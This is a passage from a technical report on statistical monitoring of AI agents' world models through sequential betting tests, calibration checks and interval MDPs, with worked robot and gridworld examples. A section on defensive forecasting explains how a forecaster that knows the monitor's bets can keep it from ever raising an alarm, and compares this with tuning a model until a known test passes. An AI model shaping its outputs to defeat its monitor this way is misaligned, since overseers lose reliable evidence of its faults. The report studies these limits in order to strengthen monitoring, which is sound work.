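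But the same bet does poorly when the model's error is smaller. At a true rate of 0.90 it needs about 307 attempts, compared with 145 for the best bet, and at 0.92 it loses money. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) studies single-round bets of this worst-case kind and contrasts them with strategies that adapt to the data and need no alternative specified in advance.

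A mixture, in which the monitor splits its starting money over several rivals to the model, depends less on the operator's guess. With equal shares on m rivals, its log-wealth is behind that of the best of these bets by at most log m, however long the robot runs. With two rivals this maximum gap is 0.69, which takes about 10 attempts to make up at a growth rate of 0.070. With ten rivals it takes about 33 attempts.

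With a continuous range of rivals, the cost grows slowly with the number of observations. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, use the universal portfolio, a method that the information theorist Thomas Cover devised for investing in stocks. In one version the starting money follows a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which puts somewhat more weight on extreme rates. For any sequence of outcomes, its log-wealth after n steps is behind that of the best constant bet, chosen in hindsight, by at most

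½ log(n + 1) + log 2.

In terms of wealth, this is a factor of at most 2√(n + 1).

After 80 attempts with 12 drops, exactly the true rate of 15%, a monitor that bet on 0.85 from the start has wealth of 276. The universal portfolio is guaranteed at least 276/18, or about 15, and actually has 24.5. If drops keep arriving at the expected pace, the portfolio's wealth passes 20 after about 77 attempts, compared with 43 for the fixed bet on 0.85. Not knowing the true rate therefore adds about 34 attempts at this low threshold. The disadvantage is negligible in a long run. After 10,000 attempts, the portfolio trails the fixed bet by at most a factor of 200, while wealth has grown by a factor of about e⁷⁰⁰.

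The other common remedy is to bet on an estimate from the record so far, which statisticians call the plug-in method. Wald suggested it in passing in 1947. The raw frequency of drops can bankrupt the monitor at the first drop, but Ramdas and colleagues report that slight smoothing is often enough to avoid the problem. For success-or-failure data, one natural form of smoothing is to estimate the failure rate as

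(failures so far + ½) / (attempts so far + 1),

and a monitor that bets on this estimate has exactly the same wealth as the universal portfolio. It starts by betting on 50%, the bet that lost money above, and the drops and successes then pull it towards the true rate. For more complicated observations, plug-in and mixture bets generally differ.

### Shortcuts, and where they lose growth

A lag of order log n per run does not change the long-run growth rate. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove a more general result for independent observations. If a strategy's lag behind the best constant bet grows more slowly than n, whatever the data, then the strategy achieves the best available growth rate against every alternative. Under a mild condition on the tails, its expected waiting time divided by log(1/α) also approaches the best possible value as α goes to zero.

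Online Newton Step, a popular betting algorithm from online learning, does not meet this requirement. It adjusts its bet after each outcome, but the version commonly used for these tests keeps the bet within a fixed range. Each factor has the form 1 + β(x − 0.05), where x is 1 for a drop and 0 otherwise. The best bet against the robot's model has β = 2.1, but the algorithm caps β at 0.5. Even with unlimited data on the gripper, its growth rate is therefore at most 0.037, and the average wait is at least 81 attempts.

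Waudby-Smith and colleagues show the same effect in two simulations. In the first, the null hypothesis was a mean of at most 0.3 and the true mean was 0.4. A small bet was best, and Online Newton Step performed about as well as the universal portfolio. In the second, the null was a mean of at most 0.4 and the true mean was 0.9. The best growth rate was 0.55, but Online Newton Step stayed well below it because the bet required to reach it was outside the algorithm's allowed range.

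A mixture over a continuous range takes more computation than a single bet, but a formula can approximate it. Waudby-Smith and colleagues divide the wealth of the best constant bet in hindsight by 2√(n + 1). The result never exceeds the universal portfolio's wealth, so it is a valid e-process. For the 12 drops in 80, however, their formula gives only 15, while the full mixture has already raised an alarm. Orabona analyses a different formula of this type and finds a sequence of cases in which it takes twice as long to raise an alarm as the mixture it approximates.

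The normalised maximum-likelihood code, a standard tool in data compression, scores a record by its best-fitting model and then corrects for hindsight by dividing by a normalising constant. Polson and colleagues show that these scores do not in general form a valid process that a monitor can check as data arrive, because the constant depends on the total length of the record. Codes that predict each observation from the earlier ones do form a valid process, because each prediction is a bet placed before the outcome.

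### Very small errors

Orabona examines what happens when the unknown error is very small. For independent observations and a suitable mixture, the expected waiting time is approximately

(log(1/α) + log log(1/|β|)) / growth rate,

where β is the size of the best bet and the approximation improves as α goes to zero. (When |β| is above 1/e, the second term counts as zero.) The second term is the price of not knowing how large the error is. If the true success rate is 0.9499 instead of 0.95, the best β is about 0.002 and this term is only 1.8, compared with 3.0 for log 20.

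Achieving this requires putting enough of the starting money near β = 0. A uniform or Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution over success rates puts too little there, so its cost instead grows like log(1/|β|), which is about 6.2 in the same example. Orabona proves that the ratio of such a mixture's waiting time to the formula above can be arbitrarily large. He recommends putting half the money on the universal portfolio and half on a distribution concentrated around zero, adapted from one Robbins used in 1970.

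For most agents this matters little in practice. Exposing an error of 0.0001 in the success rate takes tens of millions of attempts with any method, and an operator would rarely want an alarm about it. It matters more when the model has a small, persistent error at every step and each step takes little compute, as in a simulator that runs millions of times a day.

### What no valid test can beat

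A different kind of statistic might conceivably do better than betting. For independent data, it cannot do so by much. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that

expected waiting time under Q ≥ log(1/α) / KL(Q‖P)

for every test that has a false-alarm probability of at most α over an unbounded run and is certain to raise an alarm eventually under Q. Agrawal and Ramdas first posted the result in 2025. Earlier versions covered particular families of distributions, whereas this one places no restriction on the null hypothesis or on the statistic that the test uses.

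For a single model P, the proof compares the distributions of the record under Q and under P. Each observation adds KL(Q‖P) to the divergence between them, so the total by the time of the alarm is the expected waiting time multiplied by KL(Q‖P). Reducing the record to whether the alarm ever sounds cannot increase the divergence. The alarm sounds with probability 1 under Q and at most α under P, so the reduced record has a divergence of at least log(1/α). The expected waiting time is therefore at least log(1/α)/KL(Q‖P).

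For the robot, the bound at α = 0.05 is 43 attempts, and the likelihood-ratio monitor needs 49. Most of this gap arises because the monitor's actual false-alarm rate is about 3.4% instead of 5%. The bound at 3.4% is 48 attempts, so another test with the same false-alarm rate could save at most about one attempt.

The bound applies only when the observations are independent and identically distributed, although analogous bounds exist for Markov chains with finitely many states. It also requires a test that continues until it rejects the model. A single check after 100 attempts doesn't qualify, because it has a 5.5% chance of missing the fault permanently.

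If the null hypothesis contains several models, the bound uses the smallest KL divergence from Q to any of them. If the null is "the success rate is at least 0.95" and the true rate is 0.85, the nearest model is 0.95, so the one-sided claim is no harder to refute than the exact one. If the null allows either a dry warehouse with 5% failures or a damp one with 25%, a true failure rate of 15% is closer to the damp warehouse. The divergence is 0.030, so any valid test needs at least 101 attempts on average.

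The distance from the truth, Q, to the nearest model in the null hypothesis does not always determine how fast wealth can grow. In *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) construct a null hypothesis in which every model is at a positive distance from Q, but no valid bet makes wealth grow at all. They derive the exact best rate for any null hypothesis about independent, identically distributed data, and show that a test certain to detect Q exists if and only if this rate is positive. The distance always determines the rate when the null hypothesis is a single exact forecast. It also does so under a compactness condition, which holds, for example, for the set of all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with a mean of at most 0.5.

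### What "power one" promises

Robbins's tests of power one are certain to raise an alarm eventually if the null hypothesis is false, but this guarantee applies only to particular alternatives. The monitor that bets on 0.85 has power one against any failure rate above about 9.2%, where its growth rate is positive. If a robot's model predicts that it will drop 5% of its parcels and it actually drops 8%, this monitor may never raise an alarm. The universal portfolio has power one against every constant failure rate other than 5%.

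A test with power one will eventually raise an alarm against a wrong model, but its expected delay can still be infinite. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which the data are normal with variance 1 and the null hypothesis is a mean of zero. The test uses its first observation, x, to set a waiting period of about exp(x²/2) steps, ignores all data during that period, and then bets sensibly. It has power one against every positive mean, and its wealth even has the best possible long-run growth rate. But the average waiting period is infinite, so the expected time to an alarm is too. An operator should therefore also ask for a bound on the expected delay or, better, on the delay that 90% or 99% of runs stay within.

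Power one also assumes that the fault persists and the run continues. If the model's error shrinks as the agent learns, the divergences may add up to a finite total, and wealth may never reach the threshold. If someone replaces the gripper or retires the robot at attempt 30, the monitor may not have had time to raise an alarm. Power one also does not limit how many failures the robot accumulates before the alarm, or the extra delay when a fault appears only after a long good period has reduced the monitor's wealth.

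## Which claim about the predictions is tested

The bets in the previous section tested the claim that every forecast is exactly right. An operator may care about a weaker claim, such as that events with a forecast chance of 95% happen 95% of the time, or that the forecasts are good enough on average. These are different null hypotheses, and the same record can refute one without refuting the others.

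### Three claims about one record

The strongest claim is that the next observation follows the forecast distribution after every history and action. The one-step e-value for testing this claim is the likelihood ratio used so far in this report, R(y)/P(y), where P is the forecast, R is a rival distribution and y is the outcome.

Calibration requires only that forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, convert each forecast and its outcome into a number between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, this number is uniformly distributed, whatever the earlier numbers were. The monitor chooses a probability density beforehand, and the e-value is the value of that density at the number.

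The remaining claim concerns a score, which grades each forecast against its outcome (lower is better). The null hypothesis is that the average expected score so far is at most some bound b, and a confidence sequence for that average tests this. A stricter null hypothesis is that the expected score is at most b at every step. Under that hypothesis, if scores are never negative, 1 + β(score − b) is an e-value for any β between 0 and 1/b.

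A correct model is always calibrated, so an alarm from a calibration test also rejects the strongest claim, that the model is correct. However, a correct model can fail a bound on its score, because even the right forecast of a coin toss scores badly.

### Right on average and wrong in every case

Suppose half the parcels on the belt are boxes and half are bags, in random order. The robot successfully grips 90% of boxes and 50% of bags, but its model predicts a 70% chance of success for both. Overall, 70% of attempts succeed, as predicted. A planner that relies on this model has no basis for choosing boxes over bags, although boxes are far easier to grip.

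A monitor that records only successes and failures cannot expect to profit here by betting against the model. The next attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 whatever happened before, so every bet at the model's odds is fair, as it would be if the model were perfect.

A monitor that also sees the type of parcel can bet on 0.9 for boxes and 0.5 for bags. Its factors are 1.29 after a success and 0.33 after a failure with a box, and 0.71 and 1.67 with a bag. The growth rate is the average of the two KL divergences,

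½ × 0.116 + ½ × 0.087 = 0.102,

so at α = 0.05 the alarm takes about 3.00/0.102, or 29 attempts.

If boxes and bags come in runs, past outcomes give some information about the next parcel's type. For example, if the next parcel is of the same type with probability 0.9, the success rate is 0.746 after a success and 0.593 after a failure. A monitor that bets on these two rates has a growth rate of 0.011 and needs about 265 attempts to detect the fault. This is much slower than a monitor that observes the parcel, but the fault can now be detected from outcomes alone.

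*Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for forecasts of a quantile, the value that an outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. If the forecasts are calibrated given the information available to the monitor, the monitor's expected log-wealth never rises above zero, even if someone with more information could show that the forecasts are wrong. The paper's monitor bets on a weighted sum of features, such as the day of the week, and learns the weights as it runs.

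One experiment monitored sales forecasts for 1,115 shops made by Chronos-2, a general-purpose time-series model. Monitors without features rarely rejected the forecasts of central quantiles. Monitors with a feature marking promotion days or Saturdays rejected them far more often. Adding features did not always help, because a monitor with one informative feature can reject sooner than one that must learn weights for many.

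According to Valentin, a finite sample cannot test whether the predictions are correct in every case. Such a sample can refute that claim, as the bet on boxes and bags does, but cannot confirm it.

An operator may also want to know which part of a model has failed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, and the forecasts become too low even if the model still ranks the loans well. Xu therefore separates the level of the forecasts from their slope, which measures how strongly the model's log-odds relate to actual early repayment. To test the slope alone, Xu takes the month's number of early repayments as given and bets only on which loans they were.

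On US loan data from January 2016 to August 2025, the level monitor raised its first alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The test of whether the slope had fallen below a fixed floor never raised an alarm for either model. Another of Xu's monitors, which tests whether the slope is constant, signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018. In simulations with a constant slope, it signalled a fall in fewer than 2% of runs. The two slope results are compatible because a slope can fall and still be above the floor.

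### The probability integral transform

The number between 0 and 1 that Arnold and colleagues use is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model assigned to a value no larger than the one that occurred. Suppose the model's prediction for how long a grip takes is a normal distribution with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. If the grip takes 11.6 seconds, the PIT is 0.945.

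If the forecasts are calibrated, the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model is overconfident, too many outcomes land in the tails of its forecasts and the histogram of PITs is U-shaped. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are consistently too high or too low produce a slope.

The PIT needs randomisation when the outcome has only a few possible values. With a forecast success rate of 0.7, the monitor draws the PIT at random between 0 and 0.3 after a failure, and between 0.3 and 1 after a success. In the example above, 10% of the PITs for boxes and 50% of those for bags fall in the lower range. Overall, 30% do, so the combined histogram is flat.

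Arnold and colleagues use beta distributions, a two-parameter family that can take all of these shapes. Before each outcome, their monitor fits the two parameters to the earlier PITs, and the factor is the fitted density at the new PIT. If the fitted density is the U-shaped Beta(½, ½), for example, the factor is 1.40 for the slow grip and 0.64 for a grip of exactly 10 seconds. The first ten factors are set to 1 so that the fit has some data to start from. A more flexible version estimates the density without assuming a family, but the user has to make more choices.

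Their paper also describes a forecaster who is calibrated even though every forecast is wrong. Each day's value is the previous day's value plus standard normal noise. The forecaster takes the correct distribution, shifts a copy of it up or down by 1 according to a coin toss, and announces an equal mixture of the original and the shifted copy. The resulting PITs are independent and uniform. A monitor that used the coin toss could profit, but it would be testing a stronger claim than calibration.

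Overcautious forecasts may be acceptable for a robot near a cliff, so Valentin proposes one-sided tests that reject only overconfidence. One such test folds the PIT, replacing U with V = |2U − 1|, which is near 1 for outcomes in either tail. If the model is not overconfident, V tends to be no larger than a uniform variable, and Arnold and colleagues show that any increasing density then gives a valid e-value. For instance, the density ½ + V gives an e-value of 1.39 for the slow grip and 0.5 for an outcome at the forecast median, so an overcautious model reduces the monitor's accumulated evidence against it. Valentin also allows for small deviations that don't matter in operation, because a test that allows none will reject almost any real model given enough data.

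An agent usually observes many quantities at once, but the PIT applies to only one at a time. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, reduce the observation to a single number, such as its mean or its spread, and do the same to samples from the forecast. The monitor then checks whether the observed number is equally likely to take any rank among the sampled ones. A poorly chosen summary can hide bad forecasts. For example, one older method ranks a vector by how many others it exceeds in every dimension at once. In high dimensions, few vectors can be compared this way, so most ranks are ties that the method breaks at random, and the histogram of ranks is flat however bad the forecasts are.

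### PITMonitor and changes in the PITs

PITMonitor, the method that detects only changes, also uses PITs. Its null hypothesis is that the PITs are independent and identically distributed, but not necessarily uniform.

The method ranks each new PIT among all those seen so far. If the PITs are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. Farran converts the rank into a p-value and bets on it using a 100-bin histogram of the earlier p-values. Applying the same increasing function to every PIT would not change the ranks, so the shape of the PIT distribution cannot affect the result. A change from a U-shaped PIT histogram to a flat one can set off the alarm, even though the model has improved.

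An agent's PITs can change because its policy changes, even if the model and the environment stay the same. For example, if the robot starts to pick boxes four times out of five, its overall success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and the PITs shift.

Farran counted false alarms on 10,000 streams from a synthetic regression problem, with a neural network as the forecaster. Each stream continued for another 2,500 steps after a change. The table compares PITMonitor's average detection delay with that of ADWIN, the strongest of the standard detectors.

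| Type of change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, affecting all inputs | 77 steps | 27 steps |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 steps | 27 steps |
| Local, spreading in three stages | 1,919 steps | 115 steps |

PITMonitor detected all three kinds of change in 96.2% of runs. In the other 3.8%, it had raised a false alarm before the change, so it missed no changes within the 2,500 steps. But with local drift, the average alarm came after more than three-quarters of those steps.

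At first, local drift affects only some inputs, so most PITs look the same as before. Each new PIT also joins the sample that the method uses to rank later ones, so PITs affected by the drift stand out less over time. The method also divides its starting money among all possible times of change, with less for later times. A bet that begins at step 2,501 has to grow by a factor of about 125 million to raise an alarm on its own at α = 0.05. ADWIN is much faster in this benchmark, but it has no false-alarm guarantee for the whole stream.

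### Scores, and comparison with another forecaster

Henzinger and colleagues' alignment monitor reports how good the forecasts have been, as an interval instead of a verdict. The user chooses a bounded score. For a forecast y and an observed outcome x, their two examples are

Brier score = sum over all outcomes x′ of (y(x′) − 1 if x′ = x, or y(x′) if not)²

spherical score = −y(x) / √(sum over all outcomes x′ of y(x′)²).

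The Brier score runs from 0 to 2 and the spherical score from −1 to 0. Both are proper, meaning that no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution.

The monitor keeps the average score so far and puts an interval around it. After t steps, the half-width of the interval is

[√(2.13 N g + 1.76 r² g²) + 1.33 r g] / t, with g = 2 log(π log N / √6) + log(2/δ).

Here r is the range of the score, N is the larger of 1 and the sum of squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it, and δ is the error probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the average *expected* score at every step. The guarantee does not require a constant expected score, so the environment may change over time.

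In the box-and-bag example, the model's forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.18 after a success and 0.98 after a failure, or 0.42 on average. At δ = 0.05, the interval is about 0.42 ± 0.07 after 1,000 attempts and 0.42 ± 0.02 after 10,000. But a perfect model of a warehouse where every parcel has a success rate of 0.7 would also score 0.42. The score combines the model's error with the environment's randomness, so the monitor cannot separate them.

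Henzinger and colleagues run a reference model on the same observations as the agent's model and compute the interval for the average difference between their scores. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the monitor declares one model better, though neither has to be correct. The reference can be a trusted but cautious model, or a uniform distribution over the possible outcomes.

A reference that forecasts 0.9 for boxes and 0.5 for bags has an average Brier score of 0.34, 0.08 better than the robot's model. By the formula above, the comparison needs about 1,250 attempts to establish this advantage at δ = 0.05, whereas the likelihood-ratio bet refutes the model in 29. The comparison's interval estimates how much better the reference has been, and is valid for any pair of forecasters and any bounded score. An operator who only wants to know whether the model is wrong should bet with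 the likelihood ratio.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the comparison on eight Markov chains from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic systems. They corrupted each chain in two ways and ran the monitor five times for 1,000 steps on each. When they replaced the transition probabilities with their normalised inverses, the monitor showed that every reference, even the uniform guess, was better than the corrupted model after an average of 29 to 78 steps. When they instead added a small amount of random noise, the monitor showed that the noisy model was worse than the true chain after 71 to 105 steps in five of the eight cases, but it was still inconclusive after 1,000 steps in the other three.

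The user can also give more weight to some states and transitions. In one example, a proof of safety depends on a set of states that the system should never leave. Transitions out of the set have a weight of 1, and other transitions have a weight of 0.05. The weighted monitor detected the faulty model sooner than the unweighted one. In another example, the model was wrong only about states that did not affect the property of interest, and the weighted monitor correctly ignored the error. However, the weighted monitor's intervals shrink more slowly.

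A score measures the quality of the forecast, whereas a loss monitor tracks the loss from the agent's actions. Bets on scores can also fail to detect a wrong model, as they do in some gridworlds.

### Forecasts that reach several steps ahead

Many agents predict beyond the next observation. Suppose a model forecasts inflation twelve months ahead, every month. It issues eleven more forecasts before the first outcome arrives, and one oil shock can push all twelve outcomes above their forecasts. Errors therefore tend to come in runs even when the forecasts are correct. A monitor that multiplied all its factors together would count the same surprise up to twelve times, so its wealth could grow even if every forecast was correct.

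Arnold and colleagues test forecasts made h steps ahead by splitting the record into h smaller records. For monthly forecasts with h = 12, one record holds the Januaries, another the Februaries, and so on. The forecasts within each record don't overlap, so the monitor can multiply their factors. It then averages the twelve wealths.

This average is a valid e-value at a fixed time, but an operator cannot stop as soon as it passes 1/α, because by then the operator has seen information relevant to forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown. To correct for this, the monitor averages the highest wealth that each record has reached and multiplies the alarm threshold by e × log h. At α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 20 to about 60 for h = 3 and about 135 for h = 12. Each record also receives only one outcome every h steps, which usually delays the alarm more than the higher threshold does.

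*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied these tests to nine forecasting models. One was a dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common trends. For its forecasts of US inflation one month ahead, wealth against the model reached about 10,000 in the 1990s. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether a sample is uniform, gave a p-value of 0.97 for the full period, because the forecasts had been too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, and the two errors cancelled in the overall histogram.

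The model was still miscalibrated during those years of overly narrow forecasts, but wealth fell because the monitor had adapted its bets to earlier forecasts that were too wide.

In the Euro Area, wealth against the same model's one-month forecasts stayed near 1 for most of the period. It began to rise sharply in late 2022, after the surge in inflation, and reached about 10 million. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was again not significant, with a p-value of 0.815.

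The sequential tests were weaker at long horizons. For a forecast based on a rolling average of Euro Area inflation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected calibration twelve months ahead with a p-value of 0.01, while the sequential test's wealth stayed flat. The sequential test splits the 175 monthly Euro Area forecasts into twelve records, each with fewer than 15 outcomes. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent PITs, and overlapping forecasts violate that assumption, so its small p-values at long horizons are weak evidence that the sequential test missed a miscalibration. Grob and colleagues also found strong evidence against calibration at these horizons when the error was large. Wealth against one of their Bayesian models reached about 10³⁶ for US forecasts twelve months ahead during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

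### Forecasts made to satisfy the test

So far, the forecaster has taken no account of the monitor. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, consider one that knows how the monitor will bet. In each round, the monitor announces a function S, where S(p) is its stake if the forecast probability of success is p. A positive stake backs success and a negative one backs failure. The forecaster then chooses p, the outcome y is 1 or 0, and the monitor's wealth changes by

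S(p) × (y − p).

If the monitor's stake S(p) is a continuous function of the forecast p, the forecaster can prevent the monitor's wealth from ever rising, whatever the outcomes. If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p and the monitor stakes nothing. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, so y − p cannot be positive. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0, so y − p cannot be negative. One of these cases must apply because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero.

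The resulting forecasts can be useless. Suppose the monitor checks only whether the number of successes matches the sum of the forecasts. The forecaster can pass by announcing 1 when successes so far exceed that sum and 0 when they fall short. This keeps the two totals within 1 of each other and requires no knowledge of the parcels.

Vovk and colleagues also use a more demanding test, which requires better forecasts. Its bets check each level of forecast separately, so a forecaster passes only if about 70% of attempts with a forecast near 0.7 succeed. Against such bets on 1,000 random bits, the defensive forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard estimator based on the frequency so far. But a forecaster can pass this test too while ignoring useful information, as the model of boxes and bags does. If the bets also depend on the type of parcel, the defensive forecaster has to get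 its forecasts right for each type.

A counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid shows why continuity matters. In it, each attempt succeeds exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. A monitor that can distinguish forecasts just below 0.5 from those just above it will then expose any deterministic forecaster. Against continuous bets, the defensive forecasts approach 0.5, and no observer with limited precision can detect the fault. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) extends the result to discontinuous bets by letting the forecaster randomise. A related lemma in *Predictions as statements and decisions* covers many kinds of outcome besides success and failure, and requires the monitor to reveal its strategy only one round at a time.

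Most predictive models are not built to evade their monitor, but a developer who keeps adjusting a model until a known test no longer rejects it is doing something similar. The lack of a rejection is then evidence only about the errors that the test's bets cover.

Choosing the bet at random from a known list does not solve the problem. The average wealth over the list is the wealth of a continuous strategy, so the forecaster can keep that average at or below 1. At any given time, at most one bet in twenty, by weight, can therefore have wealth of 20 or more. A monitor does better with information that the forecaster lacks. If only the monitor can see whether the next parcel is a box or a bag, the forecaster cannot tell which forecast would reduce the stake to zero.

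## Testing a range of possible environments instead of one model

Suppose the warehouse engineers estimated the robot's success rate at 0.95 from 400 trial grips. An estimate from 400 grips is typically off by about one percentage point, so the true rate could easily be 0.94. A monitor with power one will eventually raise an alarm over that difference, after about 3,000 attempts if it bets on the true rate. The alarm would not count as false, because the model is wrong, but the operator would learn nothing useful from it.

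The same objection applies to any model fitted to data. Henzinger and colleagues hold that all models are wrong but some are useful, so their alignment monitor measures how well a model predicts instead of testing whether it is exactly right. Kurečka and colleagues consider monitoring a single learned model uninformative, since the operator is almost certain beforehand that an alarm is warranted. They keep the test but widen the null hypothesis to a set of models large enough to plausibly contain the true environment.

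### Bets that are fair for a whole set

With 400 grips, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.93 to 0.97. The new null hypothesis is that the success rate at every attempt lies in that range. The monitor can still bet on 0.85, but it now bets at the odds for 0.93, because that is the rate in the range closest to 0.85. The bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 0.85/0.93 = 0.914 after a success and by 0.15/0.07 = 2.14 after a failure. The expected factor is 1 if the true rate is 0.93 and 0.95 if it is 0.97.

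A bet is fair for a set if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the set. This bet is fair, so Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm as before. At α = 0.05, the alarm takes about 79 attempts instead of 43 if the true rate is 0.85. If the true rate is 0.94, the probability of an alarm is at most 5%, however long the robot runs.

For an agent with many states and actions, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. An interval MDP replaces each probability with a range. The null hypothesis is that, after every history, the true distribution of the next state lies within these ranges. This distribution may change at every step, regardless of the earlier ones, a property called rectangularity. Drift within the ranges is therefore consistent with the null hypothesis.

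Kurečka and colleagues allow the set to be any polytope, meaning all mixtures of a finite list of distributions. The expected payoff of a bet is linear in the distribution, so a bet is fair for the whole polytope if it is fair for each distribution on the list. For example, an engineer who trains five neural networks to predict the next state can use all mixtures of the five forecasts as the set, and needs only five checks to confirm that a bet is fair.

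In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn the ranges from simulation runs. They assign each transition an initial interval, update it with the observed frequencies, and use a conformance test to find where the model needs more refinement. Their monitor estimates the risk of a safety violation by taking the worst case over all models in the ranges. This estimate is sure to be cautious only if the true system is within those ranges.

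The false-alarm guarantee also depends on the learned set containing the true environment. If it does so with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm over a correctly learned model is at most α + δ. The set must contain the true values for all transitions at once. If an engineer uses a separate 95% interval for each of 1,000 transitions, about 50 intervals will miss the true value, and the original objection applies again.

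### The windy line world

Kurečka and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that chooses to move left or right along a line of cells. In the model, the agent reaches the intended neighbouring cell with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. A move off the end of the line leaves it in place. The interval model widens 0.75 to the range 0.65 to 0.85. In the real environment, a wind adds 0.2 to the probability of landing one cell to the right, so a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.95 and a move to the left with probability 0.55, both of which are outside the range.

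Their example of a fair bet applies when the agent moves right. It pays 1.1 if the agent goes right and 0.4 if it slips. The worst case for the model is a success rate of 0.85, where the expected payoff is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

In the wind, this bet has a growth rate of 0.95 × log 1.1 + 0.05 × log 0.4, or about 0.045. If the agent always moves right, wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps. The best possible bet multiplies wealth by 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 or 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33, and takes about 59 steps.

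### Turning a guess into a fair bet

A monitor that must learn how to bet needs a rule that turns any guess into a fair bet. Kurečka and colleagues compare two such rules, both of which start from a positive weight for each possible next state.

The scale construction treats the weights as relative stakes and divides them by their largest expected value over the set:

payoff(x) = w(x) / (maximum over p in the set of the expected w under p).

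The other rule is the reverse information projection (RIPr). It rescales the weights into a probability distribution q, finds the distribution p* in the set with the smallest KL(q‖p*), and sets the payoff for next state x to q(x)/p*(x). For interval models, p* can be computed by dividing q by a constant and moving any value outside its range to the nearest end. The constant is chosen so that the results add up to 1. Both rules take little more time to compute than sorting the possible next states.

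Suppose the weights are 0.95 for right and 0.05 for left, the true probabilities when the agent moves right. RIPr then produces the best bet. The scale construction produces a bet that pays 1.17 on right and 0.06 on left, and its growth rate is only 0.006, because using these weights as stakes puts far too little on a slip to the left. The scale construction would also produce the best bet if the weights were 1.12 and 0.33.

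The more important difference is that RIPr loses nothing when the guess lies inside the set, because it then pays 1 on every outcome. The scale construction does this only if all the weights are equal. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the monitor loses about 16% of its wealth per step if the true success rate is 0.75. A monitor usually encounters many states where the model is adequate and a few where it is not, so these losses can cancel the evidence from those few states.

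RIPr also leaves out no useful bets. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for a polytope, for every fair bet there is an RIPr bet that pays at least as much on every outcome.

### Why no other valid monitor is faster

For some null hypotheses, an e-process can detect faults that no betting scheme can. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this never happens for polytopic, rectangular models. For any monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most α, there is a betting monitor that has the same guarantee and raises its alarm no later on every history that the model allows.

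To prove this, start with a valid monitor and define a process that is 0 until the monitor raises an alarm and 1/α from then on. This is an e-process because the probability of an alarm is at most α under every environment in the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis is fork-convex, meaning that if two environments are in it, so is one that follows the first up to some time and then switches to a mixture of the two. An existing theorem shows that, for fork-convex sets like this one, every e-process has a supermartingale that is always at least as large. After a small correction to its starting value, this supermartingale is the wealth of a betting monitor, and it reaches 1/α by the time of the original alarm.

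The theorem depends on a broad null hypothesis. In the earlier example, the warehouse is either dry throughout, with 5% failures, or damp throughout, with 25%. A monitor can eventually reject both possibilities if the true failure rate is 15%. The interval model allows any rate from 5% to 25% at each attempt, including 15%, so no valid monitor of that model can reliably detect that the true rate is neither 5% nor 25%. The theorem shows that betting is the best way to test the interval model, but the operator may have known enough to test a smaller set of environments.

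### What the monitor looks at

The theorem also does not specify which bets to place. In the line world, Kurečka and colleagues used 13 cells, α = 0.05, and an agent that chose left 90% of the time. The approximate average detection times were as follows.

| Monitor | With its best fixed bet | While learning its bet |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true wind | 130 steps | – |
| Uses coordinates | 175 steps | 350 steps |
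| Uses a score | 650 steps | 1,200 steps |
| Learns each transition separately | – | 2,100 steps |

The 130 steps follow from the growth rates. The best bet grows at 0.051 per step when the agent moves right and 0.021 when it moves left. The average, weighted by how often the agent makes each choice, is 0.024 per step. At that rate, the bet takes about 124 steps to reach 20, plus some overshoot.

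The transition-wise monitor would eventually find the same bets, but it doesn't use the fact that the wind is the same everywhere. It has to estimate the wind's effect separately for each of two actions in 13 cells, which means learning 26 probabilities. After 2,100 steps, the agent has tried to move left about 145 times in each cell. Learning a single probability from 145 observations can reduce the universal portfolio's log-wealth by up to 3.2, more than the 3.0 needed for the alarm.

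The score-based monitor adapts the bets of Henzinger and colleagues to interval models. It takes into account how much probability the model gave to the outcome, but not which outcome it was. In the line world, it therefore sees only whether the likelier or the less likely neighbour occurred. The less likely one is the right neighbour when the agent tries to move left, and the left neighbour when it tries to move right. In the wind, its overall frequency is

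0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.41,

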